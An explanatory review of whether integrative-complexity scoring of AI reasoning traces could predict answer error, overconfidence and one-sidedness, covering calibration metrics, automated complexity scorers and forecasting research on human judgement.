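# Can measures of reasoning style in model transcripts predict calibration and error?

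## What would it mean for reasoning style to predict calibration and error?

Integrative complexity is a psychological measure of how a person reasons, rather than what the person concludes. Trained readers score a passage from a speech, letter or interview from 1 to 7 for two properties, differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising more than one dimension of an issue, or more than one legitimate view of it. Integration means stating how those dimensions or views connect, for example through a trade-off or a common principle. Psychologists have scored the words of revolutionaries, generals and prime ministers this way since the 1970s.

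Many AI models now write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. If the style of that working helped predict how reliable the answer is, people who cannot check the answer directly could use it as a warning that the answer is likely to be wrong, overconfident or one-sided.

No published study appears to have scored model traces for integrative complexity and then tested the scores against accuracy or calibration. The relevant evidence comes from psychological research on complexity and judgement in people, which applies to models only by analogy, and from research on models that measures other features of their text.

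### Reasoning traces and who can read them

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Developers train reasoning models to generate working before the answer, so that the answer can draw on it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists the working's typical contents: a restatement of the question, attempts at a solution, checks on intermediate results, and abandoned paths. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the working can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Whether it reports what actually produced the answer is disputed.

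Access to the trace depends on the provider. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer (*Thinking Mode*). OpenAI withholds the raw text but supplies a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar option. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. Its customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest Claude models return an empty field by default. Researchers who need whole traces therefore tend to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *LLM Complexity* (2026), which derives a measure of task difficulty from traces, gives this reason for leaving out GPT, Claude and Gemini.

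The difference between a trace and its summary matters a great deal when measuring style. A summary may keep the main ideas but drop the qualifications and connecting remarks that show differentiation and integration, or it may make a muddled trace look balanced. A score computed on a summary therefore partly reflects the model that wrote the summary. Outside users of most closed models can score only summaries, while the companies could score the raw text.

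### Style, content and logical correctness

*Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) describes differentiation as necessary but not sufficient for integration. A writer has to separate two considerations before relating them, but may never relate them. For example, three short traces on whether a new tram line will open by June could read as follows.

- Neither property: "The contractor always finishes on time, so the line will open by June."
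- Differentiation only: "The contractor always finishes on time. The safety inspectors, though, held up two of the last three lines."
- Differentiation and integration: "The contractor's record matters for the building work, which is nearly done. What remains is inspection, so the inspectors' record should count for more, and June is doubtful."

The measure doesn't depend on content, so the third trace would keep its structure if the facts were reversed and its conclusion were that June was likely. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*, distinguish how a person thinks from what a person thinks. They add that vocabulary doesn't determine structure either. A phrase such as "on the other hand" may alert a scorer to differentiation, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a higher score.

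Logical correctness is separate from reasoning style. The third trace might rest on a false belief about the inspectors, or draw a conclusion that does not follow. A one-line multiplication has no differentiation and can still be right. Suedfeld and colleagues call complexity "normatively neutral" and deny that it has any built-in connection with whether the resulting decision is correct. They give the example of the 1930s, when Winston Churchill's simple view of Nazi Germany served better than Neville Chamberlain's complex one. Scoring style does not involve checking premises or steps. If a style score predicts error, it does so statistically, because certain ways of reasoning happen to accompany wrong answers in some class of questions.

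### Wrong, overconfident and one-sided

A style score might predict any of three things, and success with one would not imply success with the others.

The simplest is that an answer is wrong. This applies to single answers and needs a question with a known or eventually known solution.

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right, which can be measured only over many answers. One dry day doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong to give rain a 70% chance. A model that reports 99% confidence and gets 95% of its answers right is overconfident, even though few of its answers are wrong. A style score would predict overconfidence if, among answers given with the same confidence, the share that were right varied with the score. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each of 200 answers. If 60% of the hundred answers whose traces score as least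 differentiated were right, compared with 88% of the other hundred, most of the excess confidence would be in the first hundred.

An answer is one-sided if it omits considerations or views that it should include. A correct answer can be one-sided, and so can an answer to a question of policy or value that has no answer key. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* discusses a related idea, actively open-minded thinking, and separates the amount of thinking a person does from its direction (whether the search is fair to rival views) and from whether the resulting confidence is appropriate. It treats differentiation as essentially the same as fairness. On that view, one-sidedness is the target closest to what the score measures. The two can still differ, because a model may weigh two positions at length in its trace and then present only one in its answer.

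### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. If a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each and gets six right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points. When a model uses many confidence levels, researchers usually group its answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The result is the expected calibration error.

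The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Each of the six right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the four wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33

Restating all ten answers at 60% confidence removes the calibration gap and lowers the Brier score to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. But a person with time to check only four answers still can't tell which four to pick. The confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. If risk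 is one minus confidence, both versions of the ten answers have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

A third version does better. The model's stated confidence is 80% for five answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
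| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A standard decomposition, which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply to language models, accounts for these differences:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers at each confidence level departs from the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share, and with six right out of ten it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the three rows of the table, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24, 0 − 0 + 0.24, and 0 − 0.04 + 0.24. Restating the confidence reduced reliability to zero, but only information about which answers were right could increase resolution.

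Recalibration has limits for the same reason. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without saying anything useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance. Exactly one becomes pope, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed rival gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so the rival is less well calibrated despite making a more useful forecast. The rival does have the better Brier score, where lower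 is better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

### Existing ways of estimating reliability

A style score would enter a field that already has three main methods.

**Stated confidence** is the probability, in words or numbers, that a model gives of being right. It is easy to collect, but its quality varies greatly from task to task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, was tested on detecting AI-generated portraits, its mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On question answering with an AI agent, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports about 98% confidence and 82% accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave the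 Ultra version 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of resolving one was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. It tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved, so its confidence showed some discrimination despite very poor calibration.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models that judged whether text contained fabrications were overconfident by 16 and 18 points, and the second had an AUROC of 0.67. The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence first as a number from 0 to 100 and then as one of five verbal labels, and the two sets of replies had a rank correlation of only 0.13.

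**Sampling agreement** measures how often a model gives the same answer when a researcher asks it the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers by meaning, so that "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" count as one. The researcher then computes the entropy of the groups' shares, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share, as *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes. With natural logarithms, ten matching answers give 0, an eight-to-two split gives 0.50, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The method's weakness is that a model that makes the same mistake all ten times also gets 0.

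Ghosh and colleagues compared this kind of agreement with stated confidence on 842 questions, after fitting both to known outcomes. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had stayed close to the overall share of right answers, like the forecaster who gives every cardinal 1%. These were old models with at most seven billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier systems, but in any model a measure can have low calibration error and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

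**Probes** read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to predict from those numbers whether an answer will be right, without changing the model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a probe at the boundary between trace and answer in two open-weight reasoning models. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The paper also gives another example of poor calibration alongside good discrimination. On a set called EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.53 but an AUROC of 0.81.

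Probes require access to activations, which commercial services do not give to users of their text interfaces. Xi and colleagues estimate that sampling methods take roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. A style score would need only one trace and a way to score it, which would make it more practical where the trace is available.

### From a style score to a probability

A complexity score of 5 does not mean a 5-in-7 chance of anything. To turn scores into probabilities, a researcher has to collect traces whose answers have known outcomes, score the traces, and estimate how often answers at each score are wrong. One common way is logistic regression:

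P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Here s is the style score, and the data determine a and b. If b is negative, answers with more complex traces are less likely to be wrong, and a positive b means the opposite. If b is zero, every answer gets the same probability, as in the example where all ten answers were restated at 60%. The researcher then has to test the fitted equation on new questions. To test for overconfidence, the researcher must also include stated confidence in the equation, so that b measures what style adds at a given confidence level. One-sidedness has no outcome to check against, so the researcher has to use human ratings of the answers instead.

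Intuition is a poor guide to the sign of b. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined more than 8,000 traces from language models and found that acknowledgments of uncertainty appeared more often in incorrect traces than in correct ones. Anyone who took such remarks as a sign of careful reasoning, and therefore of a lower risk of error, would have ranked the answers the wrong way round.

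We also can't rely on a fit from one kind of question to hold for another. When Xi and colleagues moved their probe from trivia to mathematics, its ranking of answers carried over but its probabilities did not. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* found that the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the specialised models, while the choice of model explained only 15%. An equation based on style would probably also need refitting for a new kind of question.

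A score can separate right answers from wrong ones by identifying the questions a model tends to fail, or by identifying the wrong answers among several attempts at one question. The probe of Xi and colleagues was good at the first task but weak at the second, where its AUROC fell to about 0.65. Style could even predict error in opposite directions in the two tasks. Hard questions may draw out both more complex reasoning and more errors, which would make b positive across questions, while among ten attempts at the same hard question, the more complex traces might be more likely to be correct. A test that pools all the answers could not distinguish these two patterns.

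## How are differentiation and integration scored in a text?

Any such test needs a complexity score for every trace. The scoring method comes from personality psychology, and Suedfeld and colleagues trace its origins to George Kelly's 1955 personal construct theory. In 1961, Harvey, Hunt and Schroder proposed that people develop through four stages of increasingly complex thinking. In 1967, Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum, which they called conceptual complexity and treated as a fairly stable trait of a person.

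Psychologists originally measured the trait by giving people the opening words of a paragraph, such as "When I am criticized" or "Rules", and a minute or two to finish it. Researchers later allowed up to ten minutes. In most studies, the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale. In 1976, Suedfeld and Rank applied the scale to archival documents, which let coders score people who had never taken a test, including people who had died. Suedfeld's student Philip Tetlock extended the method further into politics.

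The newer work also ties a score to a text and its circumstances, and only loosely to the author. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) calls integrative complexity the "state counterpart" of the older trait, meaning the level a person shows in one situation at one time. For example, Suedfeld and colleagues report that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee's average fell from 4.60 around the battle of Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania, as his army shrank, and rose again once he had decided to surrender.

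### The scale from 1 to 7

In *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992), the odd scores stand for distinct structures and the even scores for transitions between them. The four invented passages below all address whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The first would score 1:

> The city should bring in the charge. The traffic is a disgrace, and anyone who sits in it every morning knows this is the only answer.

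The writer applies a single standard, congestion, and allows for no other view. An equally flat rejection of the charge would also score 1.

> The charge would clear a lot of traffic, and the buses would run on time again. But cleaners who drive in at four in the morning, when there are no buses, would lose a significant part of their pay.

This passage scores 3 because the writer accepts two separate considerations as legitimate but doesn't connect them. Adding a third and a fourth wouldn't raise the score, since any score above 3 requires some connection between considerations.

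> The charge would speed up the buses, but it would also cost cleaners who drive in before the buses start. The higher we set it, the more traffic it removes and the more it costs them, so we have to give up some of one to protect the other. Charging only after seven would keep most of the benefit.

Here the writer states a trade-off and uses it to choose a policy, which earns a 5. Under the manual, other kinds of connection also earn a 5, such as an attribute that two dimensions share or an interaction between causes.

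The charge works better and is fairer when people can easily travel some other way. If buses are frequent, many drivers switch, so traffic falls and few people are left paying. Without buses, drivers pay and keep driving, so the charge does little to reduce traffic and takes the most from those with the least choice. Each new bus route therefore makes the charge fairer and more effective, and eases the trade-off between the two.

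A score of 7 requires a general principle that organises the more specific connections. Here that principle is the ease of switching, which explains why the trade-off in the previous passage exists and when it would fade. A writer who only added ten more effects of the charge would have produced a longer passage but still scored 3.

An even score means the writer implies the next structure without stating it. "The city should bring in the charge, though perhaps not for everyone" would get a 2, since it hints at another consideration but does not name it. Adding that the council "will have to strike a balance" to the second passage would probably raise its score to 4. A text that scores 6 has the beginnings of an overarching scheme.

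The steps between scores are not equal. Moving from 2 to 3 makes differentiation explicit, whereas moving from 3 to 4 introduces integration. For this reason, Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019) argue in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* that the scores are ordered categories with no measurable distance between them. Psychologists still routinely average them, which can hide large differences between sets of passages. Five passages that each score 3 have the same mean as five that score 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, but only the second set contains any integration.

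### Dialectical and elaborative complexity

A writer can reach the same score through dialectical complexity, which comes from weighing conflicting views, or through elaborative complexity, which comes from developing several reasons for one view. Two more passages on the charge show the difference.

> Dialectical: The charge would draw in shoppers who come by bus and put off those who come by car. Traders gain only if the shoppers it draws in spend more than those it puts off, so their support should depend on who their customers are.

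> Elaborative: The charge would cut traffic and raise money for buses. Each benefit strengthens the other, because more drivers leave the car at home when buses are better, and buses run faster on emptier roads.

Both passages separate two considerations and connect them explicitly, so both could score 5, even though the second never mentions a drawback. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that the writer considered any objection.

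Elaboration counts only if it involves distinct dimensions. The University of British Columbia's *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, which explain the official scores of practice passages, warn against mistaking a list for differentiation, so coders have to judge whether the items differ enough. One practice passage gives several reasons for the opinion that an island is pleasant. It scores only 2, for some qualifying remarks. Another passage looks like a list of sources for a project, but it scores 3 because the sources are different enough from one another.

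### What coders score and how closely they agree

Coders score stretches of text about a single idea, usually paragraphs. They may split a long paragraph or merge several short ones. They leave out quotations, proverbs, irony and pure description, because these don't show how the writer evaluates anything. In Suedfeld and colleagues' original method, a researcher draws at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period under study, removes anything that might identify the source, and averages the scores.

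Scorers train in a workshop of up to two weeks or by self-study. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) describes the self-study course, in which candidates read the manual, work through practice sets, and then take a test alone. To qualify, they need a reliability of at least .85 with an expert's scores. Suedfeld and colleagues state the requirement as a correlation of .85 or 85% agreement. These standards differ, since a coder who scored every passage exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation with the expert but no agreement.

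Experts also disagree with one another. The University of British Columbia guidelines give one practice passage a score of "4 or 5", and another that had a score of 3 for years was changed to "3 or 4" after a workshop in May 2000. The guidelines also warn coders not to let their own thoughts on a topic interfere with the author's. For example, a coder who knows the arguments about congestion charges may see a trade-off that the writer never stated.

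Length somewhat affects human scores too. Suedfeld and colleagues report that complexity correlates with word count, sentence length and the use of long words, but that these correlations explain little of the variation. People also score higher when they write than when they speak, and when they have time to plan.

### AutoIC

Hand scoring is too slow for thousands of texts. *Automated Integrative Complexity* (Conway, Conway and colleagues, 2014) introduced a faster alternative, AutoIC, which looks for words and phrases that tend to accompany complex reasoning.

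1. The program divides a document into paragraphs of equal length and starts each one at a score of 1.
2. It searches each paragraph for more than 3,500 root words and phrases, which the developers sorted into 13 lists. Each list carries its own number of points, depending on how reliably its entries signal complexity. "On the other hand" adds two points.
3. Points for differentiation can raise the score to 3 and no further.
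4. If the paragraph has reached 3, the program also counts integration phrases, such as "proportional to" and "integrated with", which can take the score as high as 7.
5. The program averages the paragraph scores to give a score for the document.

The cap at step 3 follows the manual's rule that integration requires differentiation. The developers chose most of the entries and weights by judgement, because when they first tried to learn them from scored texts, the resulting word lists worked on one dataset and failed on the next. For example, a statistical method might learn from one author that "apart from" signals differentiation, but a human coder would know that people also use it to describe distance.

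Word lists still don't capture how a phrase is used in a sentence. AutoIC would give "She wore a ring on the other hand" a 3, although a human coder would probably treat it as unscorable description. The program would also miss a trade-off explained entirely in words outside its lists.

Conway and colleagues reported an alpha of .72 for AutoIC on the standard coding test. Across nine datasets with more than 1,300 paragraphs, its average alpha was .62 and its average correlation with human scores was .46. These two averages reflect about the same level of agreement. Alpha is a measure of reliability, and in its usual form, for two scorers whose scores are equally spread out, it equals 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of .46 gives an alpha of .63. By the same formula, an alpha of .72 corresponds to a correlation of about .56, well below the .85 that human coders need to qualify. The standard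 test has only 30 passages, so the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .56 is roughly .25 to .77.

The developers had used some of the nine datasets to build the program. On the others, the average correlation was .41. Later studies of other material, including religious documents and health counselling, found correlations between .46 and .53 for single paragraphs, so the original result has held up reasonably well.

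AutoIC agrees with expert scores far better than general-purpose software does. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a widely used program that counts words in categories such as causation and certainty. Some researchers have used its analytic thinking score to measure integrative complexity, but AutoIC's developers report that this score correlates with expert scores at only .14.

### The 2020 validity tests

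AutoIC's developers published five more tests in 2020. In the first, AutoIC gave 14 classic works of philosophy an average score of 2.60, compared with 2.10 for American presidents' State of the Union speeches and 1.96 for more than 37,000 essays by members of the public. The second test compared samples of the philosophy to Donald Trump's three 2016 debates with Hillary Clinton. AutoIC scored the philosophy higher in all 153 comparisons, while Robertson and colleagues' 2019 classifier did so in only 51.

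These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Philosophical prose is written rather than spoken, and it differs from debate in vocabulary and formality, so a program that measured any of these differences would probably pass too. The 153 comparisons also come from only three debate transcripts. The rival classifier gave every philosophical sample a score of 3, so all 51 of its successes come from a single debate that scored below 3.

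In the other three tests, the developers tried to reproduce findings from human scoring. On 1,100 paragraphs of counselling that human coders had scored, AutoIC also rated the sessions of smokers who went on to quit as less complex than those of smokers who tried and failed. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations, against 0.74 with human scores. It shrank to 0.39 when AutoIC scored all 6,906 paragraphs from the sessions.

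Human coders had found that presidents' complexity declined over a first term by about a third of a standard deviation. AutoIC found a decline of 0.06, which was statistically significant only because the sample was large. It did not reproduce a further finding that the pattern differed between presidents who won re-election and those who lost. In the last test, conservative politicians scored lower than liberal ones, as they had with human scoring, but the correlation was −.12 where human coders had found −.37. AutoIC can recover the direction of many group differences, but it measures their size less reliably.

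### Trained classifiers

Another approach trains a program on passages that experts have already scored. *Automated Scoring of Integrative Complexity Using Machine Learning and Natural Language Processing* (Kannan Ambili, 2014) describes an early version that reached an accuracy of 75% to 83%. The program had an easier task, however, because it merged the seven scores into three groups. The middle group covered scores 3 to 5, so it mixed passages that had no integration with passages that stated it outright.

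Robertson and colleagues kept all seven scores. They trained their classifier on 639 passages, using the presence of complexity-related words together with grammatical features such as the proportions of different parts of speech. They added the grammatical features because integrative complexity concerns structure, which a list of words captures poorly. On the official 30-passage test, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of how often it assigns exactly the right category) was almost 25% higher than that of earlier systems.

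The version that combined vocabulary with parts of speech made larger errors than AutoIC, though. Its mean squared error was 1.80, against 1.33 for AutoIC, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.3 and 1.2 points. The comparison of exact matches also put AutoIC at a disadvantage, because Robertson and colleagues rounded its decimal scores down, so a 3.9 counted as a 3.

Both systems were poor at recognising integration. AutoIC matched the expert score on seven of the 59 training passages that experts had scored 4, 5 or 7. The vocabulary-based classifier matched four, and the other versions almost none. Robertson and colleagues point to imbalanced training data as a reason. About three-quarters of the passages were student answers or extracts from the New Testament, which cover a narrow range of scores, so the classifier had few examples of integration to learn from.

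The results improve with more examples. *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning* (Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues, 2022) used 4,800 online comments about religion in public life, half in English and half in German, scored by trained coders. It first tested a formula that other researchers had devised for parliamentary debates, which adds seven LIWC categories and subtracts three. The formula's correlation with the human scores was −.07 in English and .01 in German.

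Dobbrick and colleagues then kept the same word categories but let a learning algorithm decide how to combine them. With all of LIWC's categories except word count, the correlations rose to .70 and .71. The formula had failed largely because its weights were wrong. It gave long words a positive weight and words such as "but" and "except" a negative weight of the same size. In one of the fitted English models, the weight for words such as "but" and "except" was 21 times as large as the weight for long words. Each model was tested on the same kind of comments it had learned from, so these correlations do not show how well it would score speeches, let alone a language model's reasoning.

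### Language models as scorers

A language model can take in a whole passage, which should help it distinguish a stated trade-off from an incidental "but". No published study appears to have asked a current model for scores from 1 to 7 and compared them with those of expert coders. The existing evidence concerns related concepts.

In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had expert coders and several language models, including GPT-4, classify accounts of a workplace conflict written by 347 Canadian and American adults. They classified the accounts for open-mindedness, perspective-taking, intellectual humility and the search for a compromise. The models agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, and the best model had a median kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of .80. The models did somewhat worse on intellectual humility.

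Perspective-taking resembles differentiation, and searching for a compromise can be a form of integration. The result is encouraging, but someone can look for a compromise without explaining how the two sides' concerns are connected, and a text needs that explanation to score a 5 rather than a 3. The study also covered only one kind of story, which people told about their own lives.

*Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* (2025) describes a way to check such scorers. The researchers gave GPT-4o three tasks, including finding reported speech in diaries, with 1,500 labelled texts for each task. They refined their instructions on a third of the texts and tested the final version on the rest, so that the instructions couldn't be fitted to the test cases. They concluded that the model could code texts validly if researchers checked its errors and revised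 the instructions in this way.

Raw agreement can also mislead. In the diary task, two human coders agreed on 86% of the passages they both labelled, but their chance-corrected agreement was only .66. The human labels were not fully independent of GPT, the model under test, because the first coder had discussed the coding with it as well as with colleagues.

Researchers in China used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate additional English training text for a smaller neural network that scores integrative complexity. The network's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of .62 for integrative complexity, .60 for elaborative complexity and .51 for dialectical complexity. On Chinese texts, the correlation was only .31 until the researchers trained the network on a small Chinese sample, after which it reached .73.

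All of these models are several generations old, and current ones may well come closer to expert scores. Testing that would require new passages, because the official practice sets and their explained answers have been online for two decades and a model may have learned them in training. Coders would need to score the new passages without seeing the model's ratings, and many of the passages should score 4 or above, the range where the earlier systems did worst.

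### What a correlation of .46 means for one passage

AutoIC's correlation of .46 with human scores means that it accounts for 21% of the variation in them (.46² = .21). Suppose that human scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and that AutoIC rates a passage one standard deviation above its own average. The best estimate of the human score is then 2.46, with a typical error of √(1 − .21) = 0.89 points. Guessing the average every time would give a typical error of 1 point. A 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the passage could show anything from no differentiation to the first signs of integration.

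Ranking passages is easier. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the one of two passages with the higher automated score also has the higher human score with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The table applies both calculations to several of the correlations reported above.

| Correlation with human scores | Variation accounted for | 95% range around the estimate | Chance of ranking two passages correctly |
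|---|---|---|---|
| .14 (LIWC analytic thinking) | 2% | ± 1.9 points | 54% |
| .46 (AutoIC) | 21% | ± 1.7 points | 65% |
| .70 (trained model, English comments) | 49% | ± 1.4 points | 75% |
| .85 (minimum for a human coder) | 72% | ± 1.0 point | 82% |

These figures are approximate because real scores are whole numbers bunched at the low end of the scale. They still show why AutoIC can be useful in a study of thousands of speeches but unreliable for scoring a single paragraph.

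Averaging explains the difference. For whole documents, AutoIC's correlation with human scores was .82 in the original work and .70 in the counselling study. If its errors on separate paragraphs were independent, the error in the mean of 25 paragraphs would be 0.89/√25, or about 0.18 points. A long reasoning trace could benefit in the same way. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary between paragraphs. If a writer usually expresses trade-offs in phrases AutoIC doesn't recognise, every paragraph will score too low, and so will the average.

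## Do people whose reasoning is more complex judge more accurately?

People who reason in more complex ways tend to have better judgement, but the link is weak. Without such a link, even a perfect measure of complexity would not help predict error. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to world events and explain each forecast in a few sentences.

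### Why complexity might curb overconfidence

Suppose two people think a government will probably fall before the end of the year. Anna writes that it has lost its majority and, moreover, that its leader is unpopular. Ben writes that it has lost its majority, but that the opposition can't afford an election campaign yet. Ben's second point gives him a reason not to put the probability above, say, 70%. Anna could develop and connect several more reasons for expecting a collapse, which would earn her a high score for elaborative complexity and probably make her more certain.

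AutoIC's developers found that people who scored higher on dialectical complexity were less confident and less extreme in their views, while those who scored higher on elaborative complexity were more confident and more extreme (cited in Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*).

Lower confidence improves a judgement only if the person was overconfident. A person who claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.25, and claiming 80% instead would improve it to 0.22. But if the person is right 90% of the time, the same reduction would worsen the score from 0.09 to 0.10. Karvetski and colleagues expected dialectical complexity to help because overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in geopolitical forecasting.

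Becoming more doubtful about everything can't improve discrimination, though. Complex thinking would have to change how people use evidence, for example by stopping a first impression from biasing how they interpret what they read afterwards.

Early experiments tried to produce more complex thinking by making people accountable, meaning that they expected to have to justify their views. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict those people's other answers. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that the accountable participants predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence, and that they also thought in more complex ways, which statistically accounted for both improvements. But the experimenters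 varied only accountability. Accountable people may simply have read the evidence more carefully, which could have made their thinking more complex and their predictions more accurate.

Ruscio (2000) found a more mixed result in a clinical prediction experiment with 112 people. Accountability improved their confidence judgements under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

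In his best-known study, Tetlock followed about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and other experts, who made some 28,000 predictions over many years. On average, their predictions were only slightly better than random guessing. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes two overlapping groups of experts. Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to many different subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes used many tools and sources, and were much less sure of themselves. When explaining a forecast, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used words like "although" and "but". This difference is close to the distinction between elaborative and dialectical complexity.

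Foxes forecast more accurately than hedgehogs in Tetlock's research. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025, on a scale where higher is better and the average expert gets zero. Thinking style correlated more strongly with accuracy than any other trait Tetlock examined, while education, experience and access to classified information had no significant correlation.

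This evidence is indirect because Gardner and Tetlock only describe how the experts talked and don't give a correlation between complexity scores and accuracy. A reviewer of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the book about the study, does mention coding rules for categorising what individuals said. Foxes also sought out more varied information, so being a fox involves more than how someone structures an explanation. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, nevertheless concluded that the political expert who bores people with a cloud of "howevers" is "probably right". Testing that claim requires scoring the text of forecasts whose outcomes are known.

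### What forecasters' explanations predict

Karvetski, Tetlock and colleagues used AutoIC to score forecasters' explanations from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They also trained a classifier to detect comparison classes, which are groups of similar past cases used to estimate how often something happens. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. A forecaster who noted that the last such launch was in 2017 was using a comparison class, while one who wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored was not.

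Karvetski and colleagues' first study covered a 2019 tournament with 399 questions. The forecasters were paid online workers who could see one another's forecasts but did not work in teams. The researchers used each person's first explanation for each question, leaving out explanations under ten words and people with fewer than ten forecasts. This left 27,507 explanations by 485 people, averaging 73 words each. To allow for differences in difficulty, they measured how much better or worse each forecast's Brier score was than that of a consensus forecast from the same day. They then averaged accuracy and text scores for each person and correlated the averages.

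The last column below uses the ranking formula from the previous section to give the chance that, of two forecasters, the one with the higher text score is also more accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of ranking two forecasters correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | 56% |
| Comparison classes | .18 | 56% |
| Integrative complexity | .17 | 55% |
| Word count | .12 | 54% |
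| Elaborative complexity | .11 | 54% |

The order supports the idea that weighing conflicting views helps more than adding reasons for one view. But even dialectical complexity accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy. With 485 people, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with accuracy is about .11 to .28.

The second study used four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in an earlier IARPA tournament. It covered 69,263 forecasts on 481 questions, grouped into 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year). Accuracy correlated .28 with integrative complexity, .28 with dialectical complexity and .32 with comparison classes. At a correlation of .28, the forecaster with the higher complexity score is the more accurate of two about 59% of the time.

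In the final year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. These reports correlated only .15 with accuracy. The classifier's scores correlated .33 with accuracy, even though the classifier is imperfect (its scores correlated .52 with one researcher's blind ratings). The reports and the classifier's scores correlated only .29 with each other. Perhaps some forecasters ticked the box after a passing thought about the past that never affected their forecast.

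### Words that go with skill

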